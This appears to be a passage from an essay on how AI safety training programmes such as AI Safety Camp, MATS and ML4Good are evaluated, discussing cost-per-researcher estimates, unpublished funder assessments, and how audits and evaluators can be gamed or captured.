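AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned their outside assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclosed this in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* and said that Holton had investigated independently, although the directors and the organizers could comment on the report before publication.

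Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. They found 21 who had published on AI safety only since the camp, not counting their camp projects. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they counted eight (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In a survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but the rate falls to 1.6% if none of the people who didn't respond would have said so.

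The assessment estimated that 5–10% of participants became new researchers. With 100 participants and a cost of $60,000 to $300,000 per camp, that implies a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The assessment's summary gives a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000, which the camp repeated in a funding appeal. At the survey's lowest rate, the cost would have been roughly $38,000 to $188,000. Donors who saw only the appeal could not have known how much the estimate depended on the assumptions, but anyone who read the assessment could.

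Publication also let readers correct a mistake. In the discussion that followed, one of the assessment's authors calculated that the camp produced about 333 years of research per $1 million, similar to another programme's published estimate. A reader replied that the other estimate discounted future research by 20% a year. When the author applied that discount and counted only the half of participants likely to become scientists, the figure fell to about 75 years.

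Outsiders can't correct Coefficient Giving's evaluations of MATS in this way, because it hasn't published them. Ryan Kidd of MATS nevertheless thinks they may be better than an outsider's. He says that Coefficient Giving employs most of the leading grantmakers in AI safety, and that judging a programme's effects takes detailed knowledge of new research and of strategy. People in the field disagree even about whether training models on human feedback, one of the most widely used methods, has made AI safer.

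Critics replied that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring a programme's effects. GiveWell chooses among grants in global health, but it relies on trials that other people run. The critics also doubted that AI safety experts are good at evaluation, since few have any training in it. A funder that has already paid for several rounds of a programme has an interest in finding that it worked.

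Kidd would prefer a capable independent team if one existed, and supports the idea of a "GiveWell for AI safety" that would publish its reasoning for donors to use. He said he would fund it himself if MATS weren't one of the organizations it would have to judge. He thinks the obstacle is staffing, since AI safety grantmakers already struggle to hire people who understand the field well enough. Someone from Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, had briefly attempted this kind of analysis and made the more modest request that Coefficient Giving publish its own estimates for grants above $10 million.

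The shortage of experts seems a good reason to divide the work, but not to postpone it. An evaluator needs technical knowledge to judge whether a fellow's research matters, but not to find out how many alumni answered a survey or what happened to rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters was new to AI safety when she did her audit. An independent evaluator could start with basic checks like hers and hire technical reviewers for the few cases where the answer depends on the quality of the research.

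Some evidence already exists and can be obtained by asking. The audit, for example, prompted ML4Good to release its assessment, which took almost no extra work because the assessment was already done. ML4Good had fixed its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, though not before the training camps took place, and it tried to estimate results for people who didn't reply. The assessment still lacks a comparison group, the addition most likely to shrink its claims, but readers can now see how ML4Good reached its figures.

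### How each check could become a target

If funders start to reward published evaluations, programmes will publish more of them, and some will be less candid. A bad survey can easily pass an audit that only looks for a response rate, a cost per outcome and a few caveats. A programme could report that 20% of its alumni replied, advise caution, and leave its headline claim unchanged. Auditors would also have to assess how the response rate affects the result.

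A group can improve its forecasting score by choosing easy questions. If it makes only predictions it is 95% sure of, and is right 95% of the time, its average Brier score will be about 0.05 (lower is better). A group that makes equally well-calibrated predictions at 60% about difficult votes will score 0.24, although its forecasts may be far more useful. A funder can remove most of this advantage by choosing the questions itself and comparing the group's score with an outsider's on the same questions. On easy questions the outsider will also score about 0.05, so the first group gains nothing. GiveWell has taken a step in this direction by posting some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with prizes for insightful comments.

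Contribution tracing could encourage advocates to make their influence easy to detect. If a distinctive phrase in a draft law counts as strong evidence of influence, groups will put distinctive phrases in their briefings, and may resist changes that would improve the text but hide where it came from. If a group's funder asks officials which advocates they trust, the group may avoid telling those officials anything unwelcome. Evaluators can vary what they look for, but they can't prevent this entirely.

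The friendly evaluator is probably the most serious problem, because an organization that chooses and pays its own evaluator will naturally rehire one it liked. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a common pool, instead of letting each factory choose and pay its own. They also had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors then reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

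AI safety funders could copy most of this by paying into a shared fund that assigns evaluators to grantees. The field is small enough that many evaluators would know the people they were judging, so the rechecks would matter more than the random assignment. Teles worries that even honest measurement for a group's own use turns into auditing once a donor looks at it, and staff may then stop recording their failures. A funder could leave those internal records alone and ask the evaluators to collect their own evidence.

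Funders' own evaluations need a similar safeguard. Coefficient Giving could pick a tenth of its large grants at random each year and publish its staff's conclusions about them, with sensitive details removed. If it chose which evaluations to publish, donors couldn't tell how flattering the selection was. Staff might write less candidly if they knew grantees could read their evaluations, but outsiders could judge whether the unpublished ones are as good as Kidd believes.
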